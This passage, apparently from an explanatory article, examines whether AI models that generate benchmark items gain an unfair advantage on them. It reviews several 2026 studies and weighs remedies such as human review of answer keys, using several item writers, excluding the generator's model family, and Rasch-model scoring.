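No model judges the answers to a multiple-choice test with fixed keys, so the larger of the two biases in the translation study does not apply. The generator's judgment can still affect scores through the key, but wrong keys can't add more to a model's lead than their share of the test. That limit was about 12 points for Yuan and colleagues' mathematics items, by o3-mini's count, and would be three points at the 3% error rate that experts found in Islam and colleagues' machine-learning items.

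*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement on recent models. Qwen-Plus and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote 300 items from the same 100 Chinese industrial texts, and 12 models answered both sets. Two Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on Qwen's items than on Claude's, while the other ten scored 0.5 points higher. The difference between these gaps is −2.6 points (95% interval −6.4 to 1.1), so any advantage for the Qwen models was probably no more than about a point. This comparison needs no human-written test because the other ten models' scores show how hard each set is.

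People had reviewed both sets, so few wrong answer keys may have remained, and the result is weak evidence about unreviewed items. No Claude model took the tests, so the experiment can't show whether Claude's items favoured Claude.

Zheng and colleagues compared each model family's accuracy on its own computer-science items with its accuracy on everyone else's. They warn that a gap may only mean that a family writes harder items. The average scores they publish for each set of items allow a rough correction:

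| Family | Accuracy on own items minus others' items | Effect of item difficulty | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 points | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

The remaining gaps for the other four families are all within one point of zero. Qwen3's apparent handicap disappears because its items were hard for all the models. Claude's apparent handicap remains, but it is based on 243 answers, so some of it may be chance. The correction is approximate, partly because the averages leave out items that a model graded.

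Other 2026 studies also found little sign of self-bias. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) had GPT 5.3 rewrite patient records that Kimi 2.5 had written, keeping every answer the same. GPT did worse on its own version than on the original, which fits the small effect of style in the earlier experiments. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the generators' families scored higher overall but had no reliable extra advantage on model-written tasks. A generator may come first on its own test because it is the best model.

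### Choosing a remedy

Having people check the answer keys removes what seems to be the largest source of self-bias. A builder who can't check every key should start with items where the generator's answer matches the key but most other models agree on a different one, because a wrong key on these items would favour the generator. The builder still needs to check a random sample as well.

Using several models to write a test reduces the bias towards any one of them but can put models that wrote no items at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each write half of a test, and each has an 8-point advantage on its own items. Both then gain 4 points on the full test over model C, which wrote none of the items.

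Builders can also limit what the generator decides. In *SOMA* (2026), a test of video understanding, Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates, while rules derive the answer keys and distractors from existing annotations. Gemini also helps filter out easy items, which could put the model at a disadvantage. *DeclineCraft* (2026) uses different models to write and verify its questions, and averages the verdicts of three judges from different model families. Neither design removes errors that the models or annotations share.

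The simplest protection is to leave the generator and other models in its family out of the ranking, but the generator is often one of the models readers most want to see ranked. *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of epidemiology, had a second model generate new items and compared the rankings from the two sets of items, leaving out both generators' families. The rankings correlated at 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00 on the test's three parts, although each comparison used only 50 articles.

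Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, avoid that drawback by leaving out each model's own items only. Nineteen models wrote 30 mathematics problems each and answered everyone else's. Raw percentages would then be unfair, because the author of the hardest problems never has to face them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems had an average solve rate of about 63%. A rival that solved 63% of those and 90% of the other 510 it faced would score 88.5%, while an equally able Gemini would score 90%. The researchers therefore use a Rasch model, which estimates the ability $s$ of each solver and the difficulty $d$ of each problem together:

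$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}.$$

The benchmark gives more credit for solving hard problems than easy ones. But models still answer problems written by other models in the same family. GPT-5.4 was also tested as a solver while checking disputed problems, and it could replace their answer keys. A builder who copies this design should choose a verifier that isn't also being tested.

Whichever remedy a builder uses, publishing scores separately for each generator lets readers look for any bias that remains. Zheng and colleagues recommend a full table of generators and solvers. A small invented one might look like this:

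| Solver | Items written by A | Items written by B | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 71% | 75.5% |
| B | 74% | 75% | 74.5% |

A leads by one point in the combined scores, which don't show that each model wins on its own items. If the two sets are equally hard for models from other families, A's nine-point gain on its own items suggests a much larger self-bias than B's one-point gain.
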